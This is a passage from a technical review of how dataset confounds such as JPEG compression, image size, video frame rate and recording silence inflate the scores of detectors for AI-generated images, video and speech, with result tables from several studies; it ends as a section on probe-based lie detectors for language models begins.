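GenImage trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and the images from one generator, then tested it on all eight. Grommelt and colleagues reproduced the results with the published code. Accuracy was almost perfect on the generator used in training and often poor on the others. When they sorted the generators by image size, they noticed that detectors did better on generators whose images were about as large as those in training. The detectors may therefore have been relying on size, although the three generators that produce 512-pixel images are also closely related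 and may leave similar traces.

### Compressing real photographs

In the first frozen test, the researchers compressed the test images at quality 95. Average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.91%, barely above chance. Almost all the errors were generated images classified as real, and the BigGAN detector misclassified every generated image.

The test described earlier on real face photographs from the FFHQ collection is more informative because those photographs have no generator traces for compression to remove. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of them as real without compression, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60.

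The starting figure of 80.45% suggests that the detector used other evidence besides format and size. The FFHQ photographs are PNG files of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, like the Midjourney images in the training data, so a detector that relied only on those two features would have called nearly all of them generated. The photographs originally came from Flickr, so some faint marks of earlier compression may also have survived. The researchers give these figures only for the Midjourney detector.

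They also compared the detectors' accuracy on ImageNet photographs of different sizes. They had to use the detectors retrained with matched compression, because the original ones recognised nearly all the photographs as real at any size. Accuracy tended to be lowest on photographs about as large as the generated images in training. The BigGAN detector failed mainly on very small photographs, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test, because the small and large photographs are different pictures and may differ in more than size.

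### Retraining without the differences

For the first dataset variant, Grommelt and colleagues kept only the photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed an equal number of generated images at the same quality. They then retrained the ResNet-50 detectors on these images and tested the detectors on the usual test images at several levels of compression. The table gives average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators.

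| Quality of test images | Original training data | Matched compression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% | +13.26 |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% | +8.75 |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% | +4.49 |

The recovery in the last column of the score grid shows that the compressed images still contained usable evidence, at least at quality 95, but the retrained detectors were far from reliable. The FFHQ test is better evidence that the original detectors had learned a shortcut, because retraining would also help if the compressed images had merely been unfamiliar to them.

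Matching the compression also slightly improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators. This surprised the researchers because all the GenImage subsets have the same difference in format, so a format shortcut should have helped the original detectors there. They suggest that the new detectors may have learned more robust generator traces. Their other explanation is that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression marks, so the original detectors may have learned to tell real marks from imitations, a skill that might not carry over to other generators. If so, it would be slightly inaccurate to say that the original detectors learned file format.

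The second variant matched size as well. The researchers used only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel output. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They also trained a Swin-T, a network with a different architecture. The table gives average accuracy across the test generators.

| Training generator | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, matched | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, matched |
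|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Accuracy rose by as much as 41 points for one pair of generators, but it fell by about 7 points when the researchers trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong. They interpret the fall as a sign that the shared image size had inflated the old score. That is plausible, because removing a confound should lower scores where it helped and allow gains elsewhere.

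### Do the results prove it?

Grommelt and colleagues write that the compression results "prove our assumption" that the detectors had learned from the wrong differences. The evidence for compression is strong, mainly because the frozen test on photographs and the retraining test agree. But "prove" is too strong, because they report no repeated seeds or size-matched control, and the frozen result on photographs covers only one detector.

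The size result is much less clear, because the second variant changed several other things:

- The original detectors squeezed the whole image into 224 pixels. The new ones first cropped the central 450 pixels, which distorts the picture less and may preserve more of the generator's traces.
- The researchers balanced the number of real and generated images for each type of object, which removed some differences in content.
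- They took photographs from all eight GenImage subsets instead of one.
- They compressed the PNG test images at quality 96, so that the new detectors never met an uncompressed image.

The new detectors also had a smaller training set. The researchers point out that losing more than 75% of the images makes the improvement more impressive, which would be true for most tests because less data usually hurts performance. But if the number of epochs stayed the same, the new detectors also had far fewer weight updates. A detector that trains for less time on one generator may learn fewer of its peculiarities and so do better on others. A size-matched control would have shown whether this happened.

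The classes in GenImage differ in format and size, which anyone can check from the files. Compression shifts the output of at least one of the original detectors towards "real", even on genuine photographs. Together, the changes improved the detectors by 9 to 12 points in all six comparisons, which seed variation alone would be unlikely to produce. It is still unknown how much of the gain came from matching size.

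One more training run would largely answer that. It would keep everything else about the second variant, including the 75,000 images, the compression, the cropping and the balanced objects, but use photographs of all sizes. Any difference between this detector and the fully matched one would come from size. A similar run with matched sizes but the original file formats would isolate the effect of compression. Both runs would need to be repeated with several seeds.

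### Pairing photographs with reconstructions

Matching properties one by one does not remove confounds that were not matched. Grommelt and colleagues name two that remain in their own dataset variant. Stable Diffusion was trained on different images from those in ImageNet, so a detector might learn the difference in style. Some generators also watermark their output.

Reconstructed pairs avoid much of this problem. Stable Diffusion and similar systems are latent diffusion models, which generate images in a compressed form. An encoder turns an image into a small array of numbers, and a decoder turns the array back into an image. To make a new picture, the system starts from a random array, refines it step by step, and passes the result through the decoder. An experimenter can skip the refining steps and compute decoder(encoder(*x*)) for a real photograph *x*. The result has the same content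 and dimensions as the photograph but contains the decoder's traces.

Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues retrained a detector that Riccardo Corvi and others had published in 2022 (*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, 2024). They kept its 179,257 real images and training recipe but replaced the generated images with reconstructions.

Image size was a confound in the original dataset, because the generated images were all 256 pixels square and many of the photographs were larger. The training recipe cropped a random piece of each image and resized it to 256 pixels, which was meant to make the detector insensitive to resizing. But pieces of the 256-pixel images could only be enlarged, while pieces of the larger photographs were sometimes shrunk, so signs of shrinking became a new cue that an image was real.

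Tests on the original detector, without retraining, suggest that it had learned this cue. When the researchers shrank generated images, the detector started to classify them as real, and when they enlarged real images, it scored them as more likely to be generated. Unfamiliarity with resized images doesn't easily explain why the errors went in opposite directions. Resizing affected the retrained detectors much less, although they also struggled with heavily shrunk generated images.

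The next table gives accuracy after random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes. For the last column, the researchers also put each photograph and its reconstruction in the same training batch and cropped them identically. This changes the training procedure as well as the data, so the middle column better isolates the effect of the data.

| Test images | Original generated images | Reconstructions | Reconstructions, batched in pairs |
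|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 98.40% | 99.85% | 99.50% |
| Stable Diffusion | 77.78% | 86.50% | 88.06% |
| Midjourney | 50.45% | 70.68% | 72.36% |
| Kandinsky | 59.23% | 64.88% | 68.60% |
| Playground | 24.27% | 61.25% | 76.36% |
| PixArt-α | 64.41% | 84.36% | 86.10% |
| Latent consistency model | 58.31% | 90.12% | 91.08% |

These accuracies use a fixed threshold, but the advantage persists without one. In a test that left out resizing, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated training images, the detector trained on the original kind of data found 47% of the generated test images, and the one trained on reconstructions found 83%. With 100,000 of each, the figures were 96% and nearly 100%. Training on reconstructions batched in pairs also gave higher average precision with all six tested combinations of network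 and starting weights.

This retraining test is better controlled than the size experiment on GenImage, since the photographs and most of the training recipe stayed the same. But the content, size and production method of the generated images all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to resizing alone.

Pairing can also leave a confound in the data. Some of the photographs had been compressed in the WebP format, and the autoencoder did not reproduce the marks this compression left. The detectors therefore learned to associate those marks with real images, and their scores for Stable Diffusion images fell sharply when the researchers compressed those images as WebP.

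To avoid such leftovers, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained another detector on abstract textures drawn by short computer programs, paired with reconstructions of the same textures. This detector was much less sensitive to WebP. Although its training data contained no photographs, it correctly classified 85% of real photographs and at least 98% of unprocessed images from each generator. The decoder's traces were evidently enough for the detector to learn a usable rule.

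Detectors that rely on one decoder can miss images from generators that use a different one. The detector trained on reconstructions found only 10% of images from FLUX, a newer generator with a very different autoencoder. The one with paired batches found 26%, and the original detector found 3%.

### What pairing improves

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of pairing 51,517 photographs with generated images. Its own method, B-Free, uses a Stable Diffusion model to regenerate the whole photograph, including the refining steps that a simple reconstruction skips. It then adds versions in which the model has replaced an object or altered only part of the picture. The table shows averages over ten test sets, with accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

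| Generated training images | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Reconstructed by the autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated with refining steps | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Reconstructed, plus replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Regenerated, plus more kinds of edits and distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

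Replacing text-based images with reconstructions raised accuracy by 19 points but AUROC by only 0.011, and on images from Reddit AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.778. The detector trained on text-based images already ranked most images correctly, but many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold. On Midjourney images, it had an AUROC of 0.969 and an accuracy of 57%. Pairing seems to have helped mainly by producing scores that work with a fixed threshold. That matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the unpaired detector had failed to learn generator traces.

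The refining steps made little difference by themselves. Combining them with replaced objects produced a larger gain, but those versions of the dataset also contained many more generated images, so variety and quantity increased together.

Guillaro and colleagues also retrained the RINE detector on three datasets. It reached 65.0% accuracy when trained on images from ProGAN, an older generator, 75.7% on the 2022 latent diffusion dataset that had the resizing problem, and 83.2% on their own data. More than half of the improvement therefore came from switching from ProGAN to latent diffusion images, before any pairing, probably because latent diffusion images resemble the test images more closely.

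They also tested their finished detector on a small sample of GenImage with matched compression, as Grommelt and colleagues had recommended. It reached 89.3%, compared with 79.0% for the best of the 15 other detectors. Two of the others scored about 50%, but the comparison doesn't include their scores on the unmatched files, so we can't tell whether they had relied on compression.

### Which way the scores move

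Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose a frozen test that looks at the scores themselves. If C(x) is the probability a detector gives that image x is generated, and T(x) is the same image after some processing such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

A positive shift means the processing made the image look more generated to the detector. The researchers average the shifts separately for real and generated images, then add the two averages. If processing only makes the evidence harder to detect, they expect real images to shift up and generated ones down by about the same amount, so the sum is near zero. They take the absolute value of the sum at each processing strength and average these values. The result, called the aggregated transformation sensitivity, ranges from 0 to 2.

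To check the measure, they trained three small detectors on 800 photographs and 800 images from FLUX. They deliberately added a compression confound in both directions, using quality 80.

| Compressed training images | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random quality | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
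| Generated only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The same recipe produced detectors with opposite reactions to compression, depending only on which class was compressed in training. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and reports overall accuracy, gave similar results for the two biased detectors. (Error rates for each class would have told them apart.)

The researchers then tested six published detectors, without retraining them, on images processed in six ways. None of the detectors was free of bias. Stronger JPEG compression moved AIDE's scores towards "real", yet its accuracy and AUROC improved on average on the main test set. B-Free was stable under light and moderate compression on that set, but more sensitive on a second test set and when images were shrunk.

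The overall sensitivity can be high even when a detector has no compression shortcut, because losing evidence can shift the scores of the two classes by different amounts. Suppose a detector gives every image a score of 0.05 unless it finds generator traces, in which case it gives 0.95. If compression erases the traces, the scores of generated images drop by 0.90 and those of real images don't change, so the overall sensitivity is 0.90. The average shift for real images is a safer measure, for the same reason that compressing real photographs was the better test on GenImage. But it can still miss a shortcut, because if a real photograph already scores close to 0, compression can't lower its score much further.

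### Detectors that were never trained on the dataset

Some detectors need no training on real and generated images. One kind passes an image through a generator's autoencoder and measures how much the image changes, on the assumption that generated images change less. Another adds noise to an image and measures how much a general-purpose network's representation of it changes. Because these detectors have no such training set to alter, an experimenter can correct only the test data.

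In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested training-free detectors on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. On the original files, one version of the autoencoder method seemed to benefit from compression, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762 at quality 50. When they saved all the images at quality 95 before compressing them further, the rise halved from 0.022 to 0.011.

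A test set can therefore distort a result even when the detector could not have learned a shortcut from the dataset. Here, the distortion affected apparent robustness to compression more than the basic score, which changed by no more than 0.010 for any method.

Most of the remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose AUROC went from 0.879 to 0.979 under heavy compression. The correction had matched the final compression but not the image sizes. BigGAN produces the smallest images in GenImage, and in this version of the method the researchers enlarged them to 512 pixels. Size seems to matter a great deal for this generator, since with a different network for comparing images, its AUROC was 0.911 when the researchers resized the images and 0.528 when they kept the original size. The correction for compression was also incomplete, because the photographs had been compressed once before and the generated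 images had not.

### Video

Video benchmarks have similar problems, and a video file has more properties that a detector can use. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu et al., 2026) examines four public benchmarks. In most of them, the real clips come from only one or two collections, so a detector can do well by recognising the collection. The paper calls this dependence corpus identity.

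They first trained a small classifier using only the number of frames of each compression type in a video. Video compression stores some frames whole and others as changes from earlier or later frames. The table gives the classifier's AUROC.

| Benchmark | Original files | Same encoding and length | Fixed frame pattern, short clips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 0.999 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
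| AIGVDBench | 0.997 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| GenVideo with added real clips | 0.839 | 0.613 | 0.500 |
| DVF | 0.893 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

Saving every clip with the same settings and reading the same number of frames didn't fully remove the confound, because the encoder still assigned frame types based on content. Forcing a fixed pattern of frame types and removing clips shorter than two seconds made the frame-type counts identical, but the length cutoff removed about a third of the AIGVDBench clips, including all those from two of its generators.

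Cakiroglu and colleagues then examined published detectors, including ReStraV, which measures how smoothly a general-purpose network's representation of a video changes from frame to frame. On GenVidBench, its AUROC was 0.852 with the original files and 0.601 after the researchers saved all the clips the same way and fitted a new classifier. A classifier trained on the same features to separate GenVidBench's two collections of real clips reached 0.587, so 0.601 is weak evidence that ReStraV can detect generated video.

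The main reason seems to be frame rate. The real clips had 30 frames per second, and most generated clips had 8 to 10. Michels and colleagues had already found that ReStraV repeats frames when a clip has fewer than 12 per second. In the original files, only generated clips had repeated frames, but the common encoding used 8 frames per second, so every clip had them.

A test on real clips supports this explanation. The researchers fitted a ReStraV classifier on AIGVDBench, set its threshold to flag 5% of the real clips, and kept both fixed. The classifier still flagged 5% when they re-saved those clips at the original frame rate, but flagged 72% when they re-saved them at 8 frames per second. Lowering the frame rate also discards information about motion, so some of the drop on GenVidBench may come from that loss. On AIGVDBench, though, ReStraV scored higher with the common encoding than with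 the original files (0.783 against 0.673), although both estimates are very uncertain.

In these experiments, the researchers kept each detector's features fixed and fitted a new linear classifier on top, without retraining the full network. For ReStraV, this is close to a retraining test, because only a small classifier in the original detector learns to recognise generated video. The results are weaker evidence about detectors whose whole network was trained for the task.

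WaveRep is one of those. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) trained it partly on real videos passed through a video generator's autoencoder, much like the image pairs above. They also replaced some of the coarse detail in the generated videos with detail from the real ones, to reduce the detector's reliance on marks left by ordinary compression. A classifier fitted to WaveRep's frame scores fell only from 0.995 to 0.971 on GenVidBench with the common encoding, and it reached 0.970 on AIGVDBench. The reconstructed pairs may partly explain these results, but the released version was trained on videos from two of the five AIGVDBench generators.

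WaveRep's internal features also separated GenVidBench's two real collections with an AUROC of 0.777. But a classifier trained on those features to detect generated video wrongly flagged only 4% of one collection and 5% of the other, so the information about origin had little effect there. The same classifier flagged 81% of the real clips in MSR-VTT, another collection, which GenVideo distributes at 3 frames per second and in a small format. Testing whether the network itself learned such differences from its training data would require retraining all of WaveRep on clips with matched encoding, frame rate and size.

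## Speech detectors

The silence at the start and end of a recording is probably the best-studied confound in speech detection. Several groups have removed it from the same public datasets in different ways, so comparing their results may help explain why error rates rise without it.

### Silence in the ASVspoof data

The ASVspoof challenges are about protecting systems that recognise people by voice. The 2019 edition has two parts. The logical access part contains synthetic speech from text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud, and voice conversion systems, which make a recording of one person sound like another. The physical access part simulates an attacker who plays back a recording of the real speaker.

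The logical access training set has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 synthetic ones from six systems, labelled A01 to A06. The development set uses the same six systems. The evaluation set uses thirteen systems, A07 to A19, and only two of them work the same way as a training system.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found that the median genuine evaluation recording starts with 0.77 seconds of silence, and the median synthetic one with 0.05 seconds. People usually pause before and after they speak, but developers often trim these pauses from text-to-speech training data. Voice conversion starts from a human recording and mostly keeps its pauses.

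### A detector that knows only the length of the silence

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, gave a small neural network only the length of each recording's opening silence. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set and 31.1% on the development set, where fewer of the synthetic voices lack this silence. On two datasets from the 2021 challenge, its error rates were 17.4% and 19.9%.

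The researchers then trained three ordinary detectors with and without the silence at both ends of the recordings. When they trimmed the silence, they did so in both the training and test recordings. In another condition, they left the silence in but gave the detector a random 2.4-second excerpt, which often excluded the ends of the recording.

| Equal error rate | Silence kept | Silence trimmed | Random excerpts, untrimmed | Silence trimmed, known systems |
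|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% | 24.7% | 8.8% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% | 6.2% |

All the columns except the last show results on the evaluation set. Without reliable access to the silence, these three detectors did worse than the network that was given only the length of the silence. But the last column shows that trimmed speech still contains useful evidence. After trimming, the CNN recognised the six systems from its training data almost perfectly and failed mainly on new ones.

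When the researchers trimmed silence from only the test recordings, the error of an LSTM trained on untrimmed speech rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Retraining on trimmed speech lowered the error to 27.3%, so most of the increase remained.

They also trained RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge. Its error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed the training data. The paper doesn't make clear whether they also trimmed the test data, so it's uncertain which cell of the score grid the 15.5% belongs in.

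Müller and colleagues conclude that the detectors may rely mainly on how long the silence lasts. Trimming the silence can't establish this by itself, because it also removes any faint sound within the silence.

### Replayed speech

Chettri and colleagues noticed the problem in the physical access data when they trained the same network on different parts of each recording. Its equal error rate was 10.8% with the first four seconds and 6.0% with the last four. They inspected recordings that the better detector had classified confidently and found that the replayed ones tended to have more silence at the end, the reverse of the difference in the logical access data.

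They removed the final silence from the training data, the test data or both. The next table gives equal error rates on the development set for the network that used the last four seconds and for two Gaussian mixture models that use different measurements of the sound spectrum.

| Training data | Test data | Neural network | Mixture model 1 | Mixture model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With silence | With silence | 6.0% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
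| With silence | Without silence | 19.8% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Without silence | With silence | 11.2% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Without silence | Without silence | 12.9% | 41.1% | 58.7% |

Without retraining, the neural network's performance drops by 13.8 points, and retraining recovers 7.0 of them. The silence consisted of samples that were exactly zero, so it could not have contained traces of a loudspeaker. The network must have been reacting to the length or position of the silence, or to how the silence changed which four seconds of audio the network received. After retraining, the network did about equally well on recordings with and without silence.

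The mixture models' results are harder to explain. Chettri and colleagues suggest that genuine and replayed speech are hard for these models to distinguish once the silence is removed. But the mixture models trained with silence had error rates of only 13% to 16% on the same trimmed recordings, so the speech did contain evidence that a mixture model could use. The retraining itself seems to have gone wrong. Retraining only the mixture models could easily have led to the false conclusion that trimmed recordings contain almost no evidence of replay.

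### Cutting out every silence

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang and colleagues removed the pauses within sentences and the silence at the ends, then joined the remaining speech. They tested three neural detectors on the logical access data.

| Equal error rate | Unaltered speech | Silence cut from test data | Silence cut from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet, known systems | 0.6% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
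| LCNN, known systems | 0.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| AASIST, known systems | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| SENet, evaluation set | 1.1% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| LCNN, evaluation set | 6.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| AASIST, evaluation set | 1.6% | 23.8% | 21.0% |

Retraining worked fairly well for SENet and AASIST on the systems they were trained on. On the evaluation set, none of the three detectors recovered more than about 5 points.

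This has at least three possible explanations. The silence may have contained genuine traces of synthesis, so removing it destroyed part of the target signal. Cutting and joining the speech may have damaged evidence elsewhere in the recording. Or the detectors may have learned little else that helps with unfamiliar systems.

### What the individual synthesis systems show

Results for individual systems help distinguish between these explanations. The table below gives AASIST's equal error rates for six of the thirteen evaluation systems. The last column is based only on the proportion of each recording that is silent, without a detector.

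| System | Unaltered | Silence cut from test data | Silence cut from both | Proportion of silence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10, text-to-speech | 1.2% | 51.3% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| A12, text-to-speech | 0.9% | 45.9% | 35.8% | 2.5% |
| A08, text-to-speech | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| A09, text-to-speech | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| A17, voice conversion | 1.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| A18, voice conversion | 4.6% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 46.3% |

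For A10 and A12, the proportion of silence separates genuine and synthetic speech almost perfectly, and AASIST can barely tell them apart without it. For the two voice conversion systems, which have about as much silence as genuine speech, retraining returns the error rate almost to its original level.

Damage from cutting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss, since the researchers cut the voice conversion recordings in the same way. Müller and colleagues also trimmed only the ends, which requires no joining, and error rates rose just as much. Cutting does seem to matter in some cases. LCNN's error rate for A19, another voice conversion system, rose from 5.1% when the test data lacked silence to 19.6% after retraining. A19 converts only the speech and leaves the pauses unchanged, so the transitions between them may be useful evidence that cutting removes.

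Zhang and colleagues also varied how finely their software detected silence. With a coarser setting that left more silence, the retrained SENet's error rate fell from 20.1% to 8.7%. They see this as a sign that detectors use the remaining silence. A coarser setting probably also makes fewer cuts, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the extra silence or the fewer cuts.

To test whether the silence contains genuine evidence, the researchers separated its sound from its length. One variant replaced the silence with zeros, which removes any faint noise but keeps the length and position of every pause. Another masked the speech and kept only the silence. The error rates are for the evaluation set.

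| Input | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Pauses kept, but replaced with zeros | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Only the silence | 6.2% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Silence cut out | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |

Silence contains traces of synthesis. Given only the silence, SENet had an error rate of 6.2% for A18, even though the proportion of silence is almost useless for detecting it. A voice conversion system that processes the whole recording can also alter the faint noise and breathing in the pauses.

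But these traces account for only a small part of the loss. Replacing the silence with zeros removes them, and this worsens SENet's result by 2.3 points and AASIST's by 0.9, while LCNN's improves. Cutting out the silence worsens SENet's and AASIST's results by about 19 points each. Most of the difference must therefore come from the length and position of the pauses, or from the cutting itself.

The results fit the third explanation best, although "learned little else" is too strong. The retrained detectors learned enough from speech to recognise the six training systems, most of the voice conversion systems, and A08 and A09. What they learned often didn't transfer to other text-to-speech systems, whereas nearly all of those systems share the missing silence.

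Zhang and colleagues suggest that A08 and A09 remain easy to detect because both use white noise to generate sound. This may give their recordings more silence than those of other text-to-speech systems and lead detectors to concentrate on the speech instead. That can't be the whole reason, because the proportion of silence separates A09 and A12 from genuine speech about equally well, yet AASIST's error rate after retraining was 0.1% for A09 and 35.8% for A12.

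The researchers could find out whether A10's speech contains usable evidence by adding some A10 recordings without silence to the training data and testing the detector on others. If the detector recognised those, the problem would be that the original training data contained too few kinds of synthetic voice.

The length of pauses within a sentence may not be a confound. Text-to-speech systems have difficulty producing natural pauses, so a detector could reasonably use pause length. The missing silence at the ends of a recording is less useful as evidence, because anyone can add silence to a fake.

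### Adding cues instead of removing them

Planting a cue avoids the risk of destroying evidence. The MP3 experiment by Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues showed that a planted cue can produce a perfect detector and that moving the cue to the other class can reverse the detector's predictions. *Beyond Silence* used similar one-sided changes, including compression, noise and loudness, and combined them with silence trimming. It also found that training was biased towards the synthetic class, so a cue planted there may not have the same effect as one planted in genuine speech.

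In a test without retraining, Zhang and colleagues added silence to the start and end of the synthetic evaluation recordings but not the genuine ones.

| Added to synthetic speech | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Silence from genuine recordings | 23.1% | 25.4% | 15.9% |
| Silence from synthetic recordings | 2.7% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Quiet white noise | 2.9% | 9.3% | 12.6% |

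If the detectors had relied only on length, all three additions should have fooled them about equally, provided the additions were similar in length. AASIST comes closest to this pattern. Genuine silence fooled SENet but the other additions hardly did, so SENet must also use the sound of the silence. Genuine silence may have fooled it partly because that silence came from the detectors' own training data.

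SENet's two sets of results show that a retrained detector can use different features from the original. When trained on pauses filled with zeros, SENet performed well using only the length of the pauses. The original SENet could use both their length and their sound, and evidently did.

### Separating synthesis traces, pipeline artefacts and channel effects

Rubio and colleagues set out the possible causes in a graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The starting point, M, is whatever produced the speech, either a human voice or a synthesis system. It leaves two kinds of trace in the recording:

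- Z stands for traces of synthesis itself, such as irregularities left by the component that generates the sound wave. This is the target signal.
- C_d stands for artefacts of a particular production process, such as missing silence or a fixed loudness. These depend on choices that the developers could have made differently.

A third factor, C_i, covers channel effects such as telephone compression. It affects the recording but doesn't depend on whether the speech is synthetic.

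Let Ẑ be the detector's internal representation of a recording. An ideal detector would satisfy

Ẑ ⊥ (C_d, C_i) | Z

This means that once the synthesis traces are known, the representation contains no further information about the production process or the channel. According to the paper, a detector has a shortcut if C_d is associated with the label in its training data and Ẑ still depends on C_d when Z is known.

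The second condition is about what a detector represents, but a detector could represent the length of the silence and give it no weight in the final decision. To show that the detector relies on the silence, an experimenter still has to change the silence and see whether the detector's answers change.

For the first condition, Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording and compared their distributions in the two classes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. If P and Q are the distributions for genuine and synthetic speech, and R is their average, the divergence is

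JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R)

where KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. A property with a high divergence in the training data and a low one in the test data is a likely cause of failure, because a detector can learn to use it and then find it useless.

Silence strongly separated the classes in the 2019 data, but it barely separated them in the evaluation data of ASVspoof 5, a more recent edition, because the organisers had trimmed the silence and equalised the loudness. They had not done this to the training data, so adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to the 2019 one increased the differences between the classes in silence and in some measures of energy.

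Rubio and colleagues conclude that more data can amplify a confound if the new data share it. The combined dataset did have the larger difference, but the detector trained on it was less sensitive to added silence than the one trained on 2019 data alone. When the researchers added four seconds of digital silence to the end of synthetic recordings, the detection cost rose from 0.006 to about 0.03 for the detector trained on both sets and from 0.004 to about 0.18 for the one trained on 2019 data.

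However, it was much more sensitive to noise. Strong background noise in both classes raised its cost to about 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the first detector. This fits the increased difference in energy, but noise can also hide synthesis traces, so this result is weaker evidence of a new shortcut.

### Does silence contain synthesis traces?

Rubio and colleagues prefer to alter the non-speech parts of recordings because they assume these parts contain few traces of synthesis. The experiments with masked speech contradict this assumption for some systems, since SENet could often detect voice conversion from the silence alone.

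The error matters less for their own tests than for trimming, because they added new silence and left the existing pauses in place. The traces in the original recording remain as long as it still fits in the detector's input. Trimming removes them, which may partly explain why their detector trained with randomly trimmed silences did much worse even on unaltered recordings, although its training also differed in other ways.

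### Layers of a frozen speech model

Many newer detectors use a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. Such a model processes sound in successive layers, and researchers often compare the layers to find where information about synthesis is most accessible. If some layers do well only because they make silence easy to use as a cue, the comparison may partly reflect that instead of information about synthesis.

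Elabid and Arar tested this with WavLM Base, which has twelve such layers. They left its weights frozen and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, with five seeds per condition. They trimmed only the ends of the recordings and filled in all four cells of the grid for every layer. These are the results for layer 4:

| Equal error rate | Tested with silence | Tested on trimmed speech |
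|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained on trimmed speech | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The drop was 6.3 points with the detector frozen, and retraining recovered 1.8 of them. Across all layers and two ways of averaging their output over time, the drop ranged from 6.3 to 19.9 points. For classifiers trained on trimmed speech, trimming the test data as well added at most 4.1 points.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On the evaluation set, 52 of the 66 pairs among the twelve layers kept their order after trimming and 14 switched, so τ was (52 − 14)/66, or 0.58. Layer 5 stayed first, but layer 1 fell from sixth to twelfth and layer 2 from fifth to tenth.

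The early layers don't seem to contain more information about silence than the others, since a simple model could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer. The drop still varied threefold, which illustrates the difference between representing a confound and relying on it.

Trimming left some of the confound behind. A classifier that used only the remaining silence had an error rate of 33% to 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. Stricter trimming changed the ranking more, with τ between 0.36 and 0.48, and usually moved layer 6 into first place. But the strictest setting removed more than half of the typical genuine recording, probably including some quiet speech, so the lost evidence may have changed the rankings.

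Trimming can also introduce a new difference, because many detectors pad short recordings with zeros to a fixed length and trimmed recordings need more padding. In WavLM Base, the added zeros change the representation of the speech even when they are masked. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each recording at its own length.

They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. In this collection, the fakes have the longer opening silence, with a median of 0.24 seconds versus 0.00 for genuine speech. Training on trimmed speech reduced the error rate on the untrimmed recordings by 2.5 to 5.4 points at layers 6, 8 and 9. At most other layers, the change was too small to distinguish from chance differences between speakers.

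The WavLM results also help explain the earlier failures. Müller and colleagues used the same evaluation set and trimming threshold, and their three detectors had error rates of 26% to 27% after retraining. The best WavLM layer reached 5.0%. Some of the remaining silence may have helped WavLM, but the other detectors had access to that silence too. Trimmed speech therefore contains much more evidence of synthesis than those three detectors had learned to use. A10 was still the hardest system to detect, with error rates of roughly 20% to 29%.

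## Lie detectors for language models

Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on the output of a speech model whose weights stayed fixed. Researchers build many lie detectors for language models the same way, and call these classifiers probes.

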